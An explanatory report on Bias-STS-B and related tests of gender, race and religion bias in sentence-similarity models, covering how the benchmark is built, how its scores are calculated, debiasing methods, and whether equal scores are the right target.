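# Fairness and accuracy in bias tests for semantic similarity: Bias-STS-B and related measures

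## What is a sentence-similarity score, and how can it be biased?

Semantic textual similarity (STS) means scoring how close two sentences are in meaning. Search engines use these scores to find text that matches a query, and recruitment software uses them to rank CVs against a job description. The scores can carry social bias. A model may score "A nurse is walking" as closer to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking", although the nurse could be of either sex. Researchers test for this by swapping one identity word and checking whether the score changes. The best-known test of this kind is Bias-STS-B, a set of sentence pairs derived from STS-B, the standard English benchmark for the task. Researchers usually report its result alongside a measure of accuracy, because a model that gave every pair the same score would show no bias but would be useless for measuring similarity.

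### The task and its benchmark

Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2012) gave the task its present form as a research competition in *SemEval-2012 Task 6*. Earlier work on paraphrase mostly classified sentence pairs as paraphrases or not, whereas an STS system scores how similar the sentences are. For example, a car and a vehicle are more alike than a car and a wave. Similarity is narrower than relatedness. As Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) note in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, "night" and "day" are closely related but not particularly similar.

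For STS-B, Cer and colleagues selected 8,628 English pairs from the competitions held between 2012 and 2017. About half (4,299) come from news text, 3,250 from captions of images and videos, and 1,079 from online forums. The benchmark has 5,749 pairs for training models, 1,500 for development and 1,379 for the final test. Each pair has a human rating from 0 to 5. A 5 means that the sentences mean the same thing, as with "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin". At 3 the sentences roughly agree but differ in something important, at 1 they share only a topic, and at 0 they have nothing in common. (*GLUE* (2018), a suite of language tasks that includes STS-B, gives the scale as 1 to 5, which does not match the original.)

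The ratings come from ordinary readers. In 2012 the organisers first rated 200 pairs themselves, and the ratings of any two organisers had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.87. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 20 cents to rate five pairs. Workers had to pass a short test, and five of them rated each pair. Every batch included one pair the organisers had already rated, so that they could discard the work of anyone who agreed poorly with them. In 2017 the organisers also collected five ratings per pair and used the average as the official score. A "human rating" in STS-B therefore contains some noise, because it averages only a few people's ratings.

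### Two ways to produce a score

Most of the experiments on Bias-STS-B use BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018. The Base version has 12 layers and about 110 million adjustable numbers, or weights, and the Large version has 24 layers and 334 million. During pre-training, BERT learns to predict hidden words in a very large body of text, and so learns which words tend to occur together. Fine-tuning then trains the network for one particular task on a smaller set of labelled examples, such as the STS-B training pairs.

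A fine-tuned regressor takes both sentences as a single input, with a marker between them, and outputs one number. Training pushes that number towards the human rating. Because the network processes the two sentences together, each word in one can affect how it processes each word in the other. This produces good scores, but searches are slow because the network has to run once for every pair. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, calculated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences would take 49,995,000 runs of BERT, or about 65 hours on one graphics processor.

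Their alternative turns each sentence on its own into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. The score is then the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With this method, the same search took about five seconds. How much accuracy it lost depended on the training. When Reimers and Gurevych trained the Base models on STS-B alone, the two methods were equally accurate. When they first trained the models on sentence-inference data as well, the regressor's rank correlation with the human ratings rose to 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the cosine method.

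The Bias-STS-B experiments mostly test fine-tuned regressors, while large-scale search and CV matching tend to compare embeddings by cosine similarity. Both methods may start from the same pre-trained network, but a bias measured in one kind of score may be larger or smaller in the other.

### What Pearson correlation measures

The usual accuracy measure on STS-B is the Pearson correlation between a model's scores and the human ratings, here called the task correlation and written ρ. For human ratings $h_i$ with mean $\bar h$, and model scores $m_i$ with mean $\bar m$, it is

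$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 \; \sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. In an invented example of five pairs, the human ratings average 3 and the model's scores average 4.

| Invented pair | Human rating | Model score | Human minus 3 | Model minus 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man is cutting bread / A man is slicing bread | 5 | 4.6 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
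| A girl is riding a brown horse / A girl is riding a horse | 4 | 4.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A woman sold her car on Monday / A woman sold her car to a friend | 3 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The train left the station / The train reached the station | 2 | 3.8 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| A boy is playing chess / A boy is watching tennis | 1 | 3.2 | −2 | −0.8 | 1.6 |

The products add up to 3.4. The squared deviations add up to 10 for the human ratings and 1.2 for the model scores, so ρ = 3.4 / √(10 × 1.2) ≈ 0.98. This correlation is close to perfect, even though the model gives the chess and tennis pair 3.2 where people gave it 1, and its scores are off by more than a point on average. Pearson correlation measures whether the scores rise and fall with the ratings, not whether the values match. Dividing all five model scores by 5, or adding 10 to each, would leave ρ unchanged.

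This is convenient for a competition. Cer and colleagues found that some systems returned scores from 0 to 5 and others from roughly 0 to 1, and the correlation is the same on either scale. In a bias test, ignoring the scale can be misleading, because a difference of 0.2 between the scores for the "man" sentence and the "woman" sentence is 4% of the first scale and 20% of the second. ρ doesn't show which scale a model uses, or how much of it.

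*Task-Oriented Intrinsic Evaluation of Semantic Textual Similarity* (Reimers, Beyer and Gurevych, 2016) describes other weaknesses of Pearson correlation. It reproduces four well-known scatter plots that all have a correlation of 0.816. In one, the points would form a perfect line but for a single outlier, and in another, there is no relationship at all except for a single outlier. The paper also tested 14 similarity systems on three practical tasks, such as detecting reused text, and found that a system's Pearson correlation did not predict how well it did on any of them. Spearman correlation, a common alternative that compares only the rank order of the scores, is less affected by outliers but was no better at predicting performance on those tasks. Work on Bias-STS-B still usually reports Pearson correlation, so a high ρ there is evidence of little beyond agreement with human raters on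 STS-B.

### Swapping one word

Similarity models can respond more to the words in a pair of sentences than to what the sentences mean. Human raters gave the pair "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe" a score of 1.8, but four of the five leading English systems in 2017 scored it above 4.5. Those systems predate BERT, but stereotypes can still enter a score through learned associations between words. Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021) point out in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models* that male terms appear more often than female ones near career words such as "doctor" or "programmer" in human-written text, and that pre-training stores such patterns in the network's weights.

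The identity swap makes this visible. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, applied it to sentence similarity with pairs like these:

- "A man is walking" and "A nurse is walking"
- "A woman is walking" and "A nurse is walking"

Suppose a model scores the first pair 2.1 and the second 2.9. The pairs differ only in the change from "man" to "woman", so the 0.8 difference must come from that change. This report calls gender an attribute and woman a group within it. The same swap works for race or religion. Webster and colleagues call what they measure "gendered correlations" rather than "bias" or "fairness", because they consider fairness subjective and variable between cultures.

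The approach goes back at least to Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, who borrowed it from causal testing. They took matched pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept under test, and read any difference in the output as the effect of that concept. If $D$ is a set of matched pairs $(a,b)$ and $s$ is the model's score, their definition of bias is the average difference:

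$$B_s(D) = \mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\in D}\,[\,s(a) - s(b)\,]$$

Lu and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the next word. The log-probability of "doctor" was −9.72 after "He is a" and −9.77 after "She is a", a difference of 0.05, which makes "doctor" about 5% more likely after "he". For "nurse", the difference was 0.02 in the other direction. Differences with opposite signs would partly cancel in a plain average, so Lu and colleagues took the absolute value for each occupation before averaging over occupations. This comparison is valid only if swapping the gendered words changes nothing else. For example, changing "Queen Elizabeth" to "King Elizabeth" makes a sentence odd for reasons unrelated to bias.

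### Where a difference in score could matter

Matched pairs have been used for longer in studies of hiring. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, trace their method to a 2004 field experiment in which researchers sent employers CVs that were identical except for the name. CVs with distinctively White-sounding names received substantially more callbacks than those with distinctively Black-sounding ones. Newer studies test a matching model instead of an employer. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, had embedding models rank CVs for jobs. The models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of cases and female-associated names in only 11.1%, and they disadvantaged Black men in up to 100% of cases.

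When a system ranks CVs by similarity score, a candidate's rank matters more than the score itself. A tiny difference in score can decide who is shortlisted if several candidates are nearly level at the cut-off, though it does no harm if the next candidate is far behind. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) therefore adds one demographic signal to one CV, keeps all other candidates' scores fixed, and records both the new score and the new rank. Not every test of this kind finds bias. Yashwant and colleagues scored CVs by cosine similarity, using 100 synthetic candidates, five jobs and nine kinds of identity signal. For every signal, the shifts in score and the shares of candidates who kept their place on the shortlist stayed within the study's tolerance. Measures of rank change and ranking quality gave borderline results, but one of these was for the neutral CVs, which contained no identity signal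 that could have caused it.

Swapping explicitly gendered words also fails to test some of the ways bias can enter a similarity score. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) examined nine embedding models and found substantial information about gender in all of them. Deleting gendered words from biographies did not remove all of this information, because other wording still hinted at the person's gender.

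### Methods for reducing the bias

Later experiments compare a few ways of making a model less sensitive to the swap. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which Lu and colleagues named, applies the swap to the training text. For each sentence with a gendered word, it adds a copy with that word replaced by its partner. For example, it copies a sentence about a man who founded a church and changes the man to a woman. The copy keeps any label the original has. Two-sided CDA trains the model on the originals and copies together, while one-sided CDA trains it on only the copies, in an extra phase of training. Both need a list of word pairs, which someone has to choose.

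Dropout is a standard technique that needs no list. It switches off a random share of a network's internal values at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. BERT's default rate is 10%. Webster and colleagues continued BERT's pre-training with rates of up to 20%, reasoning that dropout interrupts the mechanism that reinforces associations between words.

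Both methods, as Webster and colleagues used them, change all of the model's weights, which takes a lot of computation and risks overwriting useful knowledge of the language. Lauscher and colleagues instead insert a debiasing adapter, a small two-layer network, into each layer of BERT. The adapter reduces the layer's 768 values to 48, expands them back to 768 and adds the result to the layer's output. Debiasing trains only the adapters on the CDA text and leaves the original weights unchanged. In BERT Base, the adapters have roughly 0.9 million trainable weights, less than 1% of the total.

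After debiasing, the model must still learn to score sentence pairs. Lauscher and colleagues fine-tune the whole model at this stage, including the debiasing adapters. Jain, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *MAFIA*, instead keep the debiasing adapters frozen and train a separate adapter for the task. Their method, also called MAFIA, fuses several debiasing adapters, each trained for a different attribute, into one model.

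## How is Bias-STS-B built, and how is it scored?

Webster and colleagues built Bias-STS-B by taking single sentences from STS-B and making new pairs from each one. The new pairs have no human ratings, so they can show whether a model's score changes when one word changes, but not whether either score is right. To measure accuracy, researchers use the original STS-B pairs, which have human ratings. Webster and colleagues used the development set, as did Lauscher and colleagues a year later.

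### From sentences to matched pairs

To build Bias-STS-B, Webster and colleagues started with the 276 sentences in the STS-B test set that begin "A man" or "A woman". They discarded any sentence with more than one gendered word, counting pronouns. This rule excludes a sentence such as "A man is brushing his hair", because changing only the subject would give "A woman is brushing his hair", which describes a different scene. They then turned each remaining sentence into a template by replacing its subject with a gap.

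Each template then gives two sentence pairs for each profession, one with "man" and one with "woman", as in the earlier example of the walking nurse. The two pairs make one matched item.

The professions come from *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), which used 60 one-word occupations to test coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Rudinger and colleagues took 57 of the occupations from the researchers behind an earlier study of word embeddings and added doctor, firefighter and secretary. They looked up the percentage of women in each occupation in figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

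This design keeps the comparison clean but makes the test narrow. It uses only two gendered words, so a model could treat "man" and "woman" alike and still show gender bias with first names or pronouns. Sentences that open with "A man is" tend to be picture or video captions, so the nurses and mechanics in Bias-STS-B are mostly doing everyday things like walking. The test contains little of the language used in CVs or job descriptions.

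### How many pairs are there?

Webster and colleagues do not say how many templates remained after they discarded some. Lauscher and colleagues report that the dataset has 16,980 pairs, which does not fit the construction. If a "pair" is one matched item, 60 professions would need 283 templates, but only 276 sentences were available before any were discarded. If a "pair" is two sentences to compare, each template gives 120 pairs, so there would have to be 141.5 templates.

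Changing the number of professions does not help, because the prime factors of 16,980 are 2, 2, 3, 5 and 283, so any split into templates and professions needs at least 283 of one or the other. Most likely, the dataset has 283 templates and 60 professions, and the sentence selection differed slightly from the published description. Jain and colleagues later gave the same number for sets that each contain one sentence pair per gender identity. That fits with 16,980 being the number of matched items, though they may have started from the same files.

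The counts cannot be reconciled from the papers alone. Anyone who rebuilds the test from the description will get at most 16,560 matched items (276 × 60), and fewer after discarding, so their scores may differ a little from the published ones.

### The employment correlation

Webster and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's score differences follow the labour market. If a model relies on stereotypes, "woman" should score relatively high against professions with many women, such as nursing, and relatively low against professions with few. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), which uses the same kind of template, defines the difference as the woman's score minus the man's. For template $t$ and profession $p$, with $s$ for the model's score:

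$$d_{t,p} = s(\text{woman}_t,\ \text{profession}_{t,p}) - s(\text{man}_t,\ \text{profession}_{t,p})$$

For the nurse pairs that scored 2.1 and 2.9, $d$ is 0.8. Let $d_p$ be the average of these differences over all templates for one profession, and $q_p$ the share of women in that profession. The employment correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two:

$$r = \frac{\sum_p (d_p - \bar d)(q_p - \bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_p (d_p - \bar d)^2 \; \sum_p (q_p - \bar q)^2}}$$

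An $r$ of 1 means the differences rise in a perfectly straight line with women's share of the job, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Webster and colleagues found an average $r$ of 0.59 for BERT Base and 0.56 for BERT Large over five fine-tuning runs.

Negative values of $r$ are also possible, and they are no better than zero, because they mean that the model links each profession with the sex that is less common in it. Webster and colleagues sometimes saw this after one-sided CDA and describe it as over-correction. Negative values can also make averages over several training runs misleading, because a run at 0.2 and a run at −0.2 average to zero although both show a pattern. BERT Large with two-sided CDA had an average $r$ of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.21 over five runs, so some runs were probably well away from zero.

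The published descriptions leave one detail of the calculation open. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* uses one difference per profession, as in the formula above. Webster and colleagues write only that they correlate "the score difference" with women's share, which could also mean correlating all the individual template differences at once. The choice affects the result. If every profession has the same templates, then

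$$r_{\text{individual}} = r \times \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}}}$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the professions' averages and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance between templates for the same profession. If the two variances are equal, an $r$ of 0.60 falls to 0.42, although the model has not changed.

Because there are only 60 professions, $r$ also varies by chance. If a model's differences were unrelated to women's employment, $r$ would still fall anywhere between about −0.25 and 0.25 in 95% of cases. The random seed used in training also affects $r$. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes 100 versions of BERT Large, made by pre-training the network five times and fine-tuning each result 20 times, changing only the seed. The task correlation stayed between 0.87 and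 0.90, but $r$ ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

$r$ also depends on the standard used for comparison, which could be women's share of each job in US employment statistics or their share of mentions of that job in text. Rudinger and colleagues compared the two and found a correlation of only 0.67. Managers, for example, were 38.5% women in the employment statistics, but only 5.18% of mentions of "manager" in a large collection of web news were female. One of the coreference systems they tested had a correlation of 0.55 with the employment figures and 0.87 with the text figures. A language model learns from text, so a model with a moderate $r$ against employment could match the way people write about jobs much more closely.

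### The score gap

Lauscher and colleagues kept the sentences but changed the measure. They took the average absolute difference between the scores of the male and female pairs, which is the score gap. With $N$ matched items, it is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,p} \lvert d_{t,p} \rvert$$

This measure needs no employment figures. It is zero only if every "man" pair has the same score as its "woman" pair, which may or may not be the right target. Unlike $r$, it depends on the scale of the scores, so readers need to know the scale to interpret a reported gap.

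Papers also differ in which of the two measures they report. Webster and colleagues' 0.56 and Jain and colleagues' 0.18 may both appear as "bias on Bias-STS-B", but they can't be meaningfully compared because the first is a correlation and the second is an average gap between scores.

### Signed and absolute averages

A signed difference shows which group has the higher score, while an absolute difference shows only how far apart the scores are. Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, calculated both for a different task, in which they trained BERT models to rate film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They then made an all-male and an all-female version of each review. Their "total bias" is the average signed difference between the two versions' ratings, and their "absolute bias" is the average absolute difference. They reported both because signed differences can cancel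 out.

Of 63 classifiers, 57 showed a highly significant bias, with 41 favouring the male versions and 16 the female ones. An absolute average alone could not have separated these two groups.

It also matters when the absolute value is taken. Suppose a model has these invented differences for two professions and two templates:

| Profession | Template 1 | Template 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
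| Mechanic | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The signed average of all four differences is 0. Taking one absolute value per occupation, as Lu and colleagues did, gives 0.1. Taking the absolute value of every difference before averaging, as in the formula for $\Delta$, gives 0.2. Taking absolute values earlier never lowers the result, because fewer positive and negative differences can cancel.

Some of the differences that no longer cancel are noise. A model's scores may change slightly whenever any word changes, for reasons unrelated to gender. If these changes are random and average zero, they mostly disappear from $d_p$ but stay in $\Delta$. If they are also normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average absolute value is about $0.8\sigma$. So a small positive $\Delta$ could come from a weak stereotype, random variation or both, and we can't tell which from $\Delta$ alone.

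### When the two measures disagree

$r$ and $\Delta$ can rank models in opposite order because $r$ depends on the pattern of the differences and $\Delta$ on their size. The invented example below has four professions and two models, both scoring from 0 to 5. Each difference is the woman's score minus the man's.

| Women's share of the profession | Model A's difference | Model B's difference |
|---|---|---|
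| 0.9 | 0.02 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | −0.4 |
| 0.3 | −0.01 | −0.4 |
| 0.1 | −0.02 | −0.5 |
| **Employment correlation ($r$)** | **1** | **0** |
| **Score gap ($\Delta$)** | **0.015** | **0.45** |

The average share is 0.5, so the shares deviate from it by 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4. Model A's differences are one-twentieth of those deviations, so $r = 1$. Its average absolute difference is (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.02) / 4 = 0.015.

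Model B's differences average −0.45 and deviate from that average by −0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and −0.05. Multiplying these deviations by the deviations in women's share gives −0.02, 0.01, −0.01 and 0.02. The products add up to zero, so $r$ is 0, while the gap is 0.45.

Model A shows the maximum possible stereotyping on the employment correlation $r$ and Model B shows none, but Model B's score gap is 30 times larger. Both rankings are correct. Model A's differences follow the labour market perfectly, but the largest is only 0.4% of the scale. Model B puts "man" closer than "woman" to every profession by about the same amount, and $r$ doesn't detect this because the formula subtracts the average difference first. A CV-ranking system that behaved like Model B would favour men for every job and still show no bias on $r$.

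The slope of the best-fitting line is a partial remedy. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* treats it as a proxy for how much a model relies on gender. In the notation used above, it is

$$b = \frac{\sum_p (d_p - \bar d)(q_p - \bar q)}{\sum_p (q_p - \bar q)^2}$$

Model A has a slope of 0.05, so its score difference would change by only 0.05 points from a job with no women to a job with only women, which is a perfect but tiny pattern. Model B's slope is 0, so the slope misses its bias toward men, just as $r$ does. The signed average, $\bar d$, shows this bias, at 0 for Model A and −0.45 for Model B. Neither usual measure includes this average, because $r$ subtracts it and $\Delta$ drops the signs. Reporting the slope and the signed average next to $\Delta$ would require no extra data, since all three come from the same scores.

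If a model gave every matched item two identical scores, all the differences would be zero and $r$ would be undefined (0/0). In practice, small random differences remain, and $r$ measures whether they happen to correlate with women's employment. So a model with a very small $\Delta$ can have almost any $r$.

### From two groups to seven

Jain and colleagues extended the gender test in 2024 from two groups to seven. They list the groups as male, female, non-binary and LGBT, which makes seven if each letter of LGBT counts as a group. The groups overlap, since a lesbian is also a woman, and three of the four letters refer to sexual orientation rather than gender. Each combination of template and profession now has seven sentence pairs instead of two. With 16,980 combinations, the gender test has 118,860 sentence pairs.

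With more than two groups, there is no single difference to measure. Jain and colleagues take the absolute difference for every possible pair of groups and average them. If the scores in one set are $s_1, \ldots, s_k$, then for that set

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}} \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \sum_{j=i+1}^{k} \lvert s_i - s_j \rvert$$

where $\binom{k}{2} = k(k-1)/2$ is the number of pairs of groups. Suppose three groups score 3.0, 3.2 and 3.8. The differences are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6, and their average is 0.53. Averaging over all the sets gives the final score for the attribute. For two groups the formula reduces to $\lvert s_1 - s_2 \rvert$, the same quantity that Lauscher and colleagues averaged.

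Seven groups give 21 pairwise comparisons, and only one of them is between "man" and "woman". A seven-group gap is therefore not comparable with a two-group gap, even for the same model and templates. Jain and colleagues also trained a debiasing adapter for profession, but they left the profession results out of the main analysis because the test data overlapped with the gender data and gave very similar results.

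### Race and religion

The original templates have no natural place for a race or a religion, so Jain and colleagues borrowed others from *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2019). Dev and colleagues wrote them for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. One of their pairs is "The evil person crashed a car" and "The French person crashed a car". Neither sentence in a pair implies or contradicts the other, so the correct answer is always "neutral". Yet one model assigned a probability of 0.842 that "The rude person visited the bishop" implies that an Uzbekistani person visited him.

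A similarity test has no such known answer, because nobody has established how similar "evil" and "French" sentences ought to be. Jain and colleagues instead compare groups with one another. They put an adjective such as "arrogant" or "brilliant" in one sentence and a group such as "Hindu" or "Christian" in the other, and check whether the score changes with the group. Because $\Delta$ uses the absolute difference, it doesn't show which group the bias favours. Scoring Hindus as closer than Christians to "arrogant" adds as much to $\Delta$ as scoring them equally closer to "brilliant", although one association is an insult and the other a compliment.

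It is not entirely clear which sentences the test contains. Jain and colleagues explain the formula with a different sort of example, comparing both "An African-American kid is playing on the ground" and "An Indian kid is playing on the ground" with "A child is playing on the ground". The first two sentences have no insulting or flattering adjective, and they look more like STS-B captions than Dev and colleagues' templates.

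The origin of some words in the lists is also unclear. Jain and colleagues say they took 11 religion terms and 10 race terms from Dev and colleagues, whose lists contain 25 religious groups and 40 nationalities but no races. The religion terms could have come from there, but "Black" and "Caucasian", two of the example race terms, could not. "Arrogant" and "brilliant" are not on the earlier list of adjectives either.

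The totals are 757,680 sentence pairs for religion and 688,801 for race. The religion total works out to exactly 68,880 pairs for each of 11 groups. At 68,880 pairs each, ten races would have 688,800, so the published race total is probably one too high. This discrepancy is harmless. Jain and colleagues then used a subsample of 16,384 sentence pairs to keep the computation manageable, which may be a problem.

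Computing $\Delta$ requires the scores of all ten races, or all eleven religions, in otherwise identical sentences. A sample for one attribute should therefore contain complete sets of ten or eleven pairs, but 16,384 is not a multiple of either number. The figure might refer to sets rather than pairs, or to a mixture of race and religion sets. If Jain and colleagues had drawn the pairs one by one, the sample would have contained almost no complete sets, and the comparison between groups would have mixed in differences between verbs, objects and adjectives. It is unclear from the paper which of these happened, and anyone repeating the test should sample whole sets.

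### Translations into seven languages

Jain and colleagues also made a multilingual version, mBias-STS-B, by machine-translating the English dataset. They translated it into Hindi, Marathi, Tamil and Gujarati with IndicTrans2, a system for Indian languages, and into French, Italian and Swahili with NLLB, a model that covers many languages. Native speakers in their research group then checked a random sample of 50 translated sentence pairs per language, except for French and Italian, which they planned to check later.

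| Language | Correct translations | Is the profession sentence gender-neutral? |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 100% | Not in 2.1% of cases |
| Hindi | 90.9% | Yes, after the team corrected the templates |
| Marathi | 89.2% | Yes, after the team corrected the templates |
| Swahili | 86.2% | Yes, the language is gender-neutral |
| Gujarati | 80% | Yes, in every case checked |
| French | No check yet | No check yet |
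| Italian | No check yet | No check yet |

The last column matters because the test only works if the profession sentence is neutral. In English, "A nurse is walking" could be about anyone. In Hindi, the form of the verb usually shows whether the person walking is male or female. If a translation system chooses the feminine form, the sentence is closer in meaning to "A woman is walking", and a higher score for that pair reflects the grammar rather than bias. French and Italian have the same problem because their articles and many of their profession names are gendered. A nurse in French, for example, is either "un infirmier" or "une infirmière". This error is therefore likely in French and Italian, the two languages that nobody had checked.

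With 50 sentence pairs, the share of correct ones must be a multiple of 2%, but 86.2%, 90.9% and 89.2% are not. Neither is the 2.1% for Tamil, although it would fit one failure among 47 or 48 pairs. Perhaps the checkers skipped some pairs or judged more than 50. The samples are also small. If 40 of 50 Gujarati translations were correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 67% and 89%. Even if all 50 Tamil pairs were correct, up to about 6% of the whole set could plausibly contain errors.

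How much a bad translation distorts the score gap depends on where the error falls. If the verb is mistranslated in the same way for every group, the groups may still be comparable. An error in the identity word directly affects $\Delta$, because only that word is supposed to change. A single percentage of correct translations does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

### Flipping words in ordinary pairs

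A more recent version uses ordinary STS-B pairs instead of templates. To measure bias, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, flip the gendered words in these pairs and compare the model's scores before and after. For example, "A girl is riding a brown horse" and "A girl is riding a horse" would become two sentences about a boy. They use this measure to test a form of CDA in which a larger language model rewrites the gender-swapped training sentences to add context.

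This approach has an advantage over Bias-STS-B because the original pair has a human rating, which should usually still apply when the girls in both sentences become boys. If the two scores differ, the rating gives some indication of which is further off. The sentences are also as varied as those in STS-B, instead of following one pattern.

However, the test no longer targets stereotypes about work. Most pairs don't name a profession, so there is no share of women in the profession to correlate the score differences with, and $r$ can't be calculated. Some pairs also test very little, because flipping the gendered words only swaps the two sentences. This happens when one sentence is about a man playing the guitar and the other is about a woman playing the guitar. Many of the original sentences are about women, so flipping does not always change male to female. To find out which gender a model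 favours, the researcher therefore has to sort the pairs by gender rather than just subtract the original score from the flipped one.

Parihar and colleagues describe their bias score as the difference in "prediction accuracy" between the male and female groups, where zero means no bias, and plot it over the course of training. But a similarity model outputs a continuous score, so accuracy could mean several things. It might mean the average distance from the human ratings, in which case a shift in all the female scores would usually change the bias score. If it means the Pearson correlation with those ratings, a model could score every female version half a point lower than the male one and still have a bias of zero.

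## Should the two scores be equal?

According to Webster and colleagues, a model that does not rely on gendered correlations "should give equal estimates of similarity" to the "man" pair and the "woman" pair in Bias-STS-B. They describe no human ratings of these pairs that would confirm this. The argument for equal scores is good when the profession is gender-neutral. But it depends on what "similar" means, and it doesn't extend to every pair of sentences that mentions gender.

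### The argument for equal scores

"A nurse is walking" does not state the nurse's gender. "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking" each add a gender and leave out the job. A rater who goes only by what the sentences state therefore has no reason to rate the nurse sentence as more similar to one than to the other. If a model scores the "woman" pair higher, its score reflects a gender that the nurse sentence doesn't state.

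Dolci, Azzalini and Tanelli (2023), in *Improving Gender-Related Fairness in Sentence Encoders*, give some idea of how strongly models associate occupations with gender. They compared sentence embeddings with a gender direction, a line through the embedding space that runs from male to female language. In Sentence-BERT, the cosine with this direction was 0.465 for "My mother is there" and 0.440 for "Someone is a nurse", so the nurse sentence scored almost as female as the mother sentence even though it doesn't specify a gender. In InferSent, an older model, the figures were 0.289 and 0.182. They give no figure for a sentence such as "Someone is there", so part of the 0.440 may not come from the word "nurse".

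A guess that a nurse is a woman will usually be right, but it is wrong for every male nurse, so the errors always fall on the same people. Webster and colleagues also argue, more generally, that a model should rely on the evidence in its input and not mainly on associations from its training. On that view, unequal scores show that the model interprets its input poorly, whether or not they are also unfair.

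### The argument against

Suppose nine in ten nurses are women. A scene with a walking nurse then fits "A woman is walking" nine times as often as it fits "A man is walking". If two sentences are similar when they probably describe the same scene, "A nurse is walking" should score higher with "A woman is walking" than with "A man is walking". The STS-B scale rates similarity of meaning, not probability, but many of the sentences are captions, and a rater may well picture the scene.

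Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, argue that the whole task "may be inherently ill-defined", because a rating depends on which aspects of the sentences the rater has in mind. They write the similarity of sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ as a weighted average over aspects $c_i$:

$$\text{sim}(s_1,s_2) = \sum_i w_i \, \text{sim}_{c_i}(s_1,s_2), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Each rater chooses the weights $w_i$ without stating them. For the nurse pairs, the aspects might be the action, the stated facts about the person, and the person the reader pictures. The first two get the same scores in the "man" and "woman" pairs. Suppose the third gets a 4 for the "woman" pair and a 2 for the "man" pair. If a rater gives it a weight of 0.1, the ratings differ by 0.1 × (4 − 2) = 0.2. The ratings should be equal only if this weight is zero, so making equal scores the target means deciding that the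 pictured person should not count.

Deshpande and colleagues propose naming the aspect to compare. In their example, a basketball player's shot and a tennis serve are similar in the motion of the ball, which goes up in both, but dissimilar in its size. For the nurse pairs, a rater told to compare only the action would have no reason to distinguish "man" from "woman". But naming an aspect doesn't always settle the rating. Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, re-annotated part of the C-STS dataset and found discrepancies on 55% of the examples. They attributed these to errors in the original ratings, badly defined aspects and an unclear task.

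Researchers could cheaply find out how people rate the Bias-STS-B pairs. Ten templates with 60 professions and two genders make 1,200 pairs, and five ratings for each would cost $240 at the 2012 rate of 4 cents per rating. Each rater should see only one version of a pair, because seeing both would reveal the study's purpose. If people rated both versions equally, a gap in a model's scores would be an error by the benchmark's own standard. If they rated the female version of the nurse pair higher, a model could not match their ratings and also score the two versions equally. That still wouldn't make the unequal scores right, since the raters may hold the same stereotype as the model.

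### "Correlation" instead of "bias"

This uncertainty helps explain why Webster and colleagues write about "gendered correlations". Anyone can check whether a model's score differences follow women's share of each job without deciding whether they should. The words "bias" and "fairness" would add a judgement that can't be drawn from the data. Webster and colleagues still make that judgement in their recommendations, where they mark lower correlations as better and advise choosing, from the models accurate enough for a task, the one with the fewest correlations.

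*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) sorts fairness tests into three kinds. Descriptive tests have factual answers, such as which groups are overrepresented in a job. Normative tests rest on stated values, such as a rule that loan decisions should ignore race. Correlation tests leave open whether the output should match the world as it is or as it ought to be. Wang and colleagues consider correlation tests useful for finding things to investigate, but too vague to show whether a model treats groups differently when it should.

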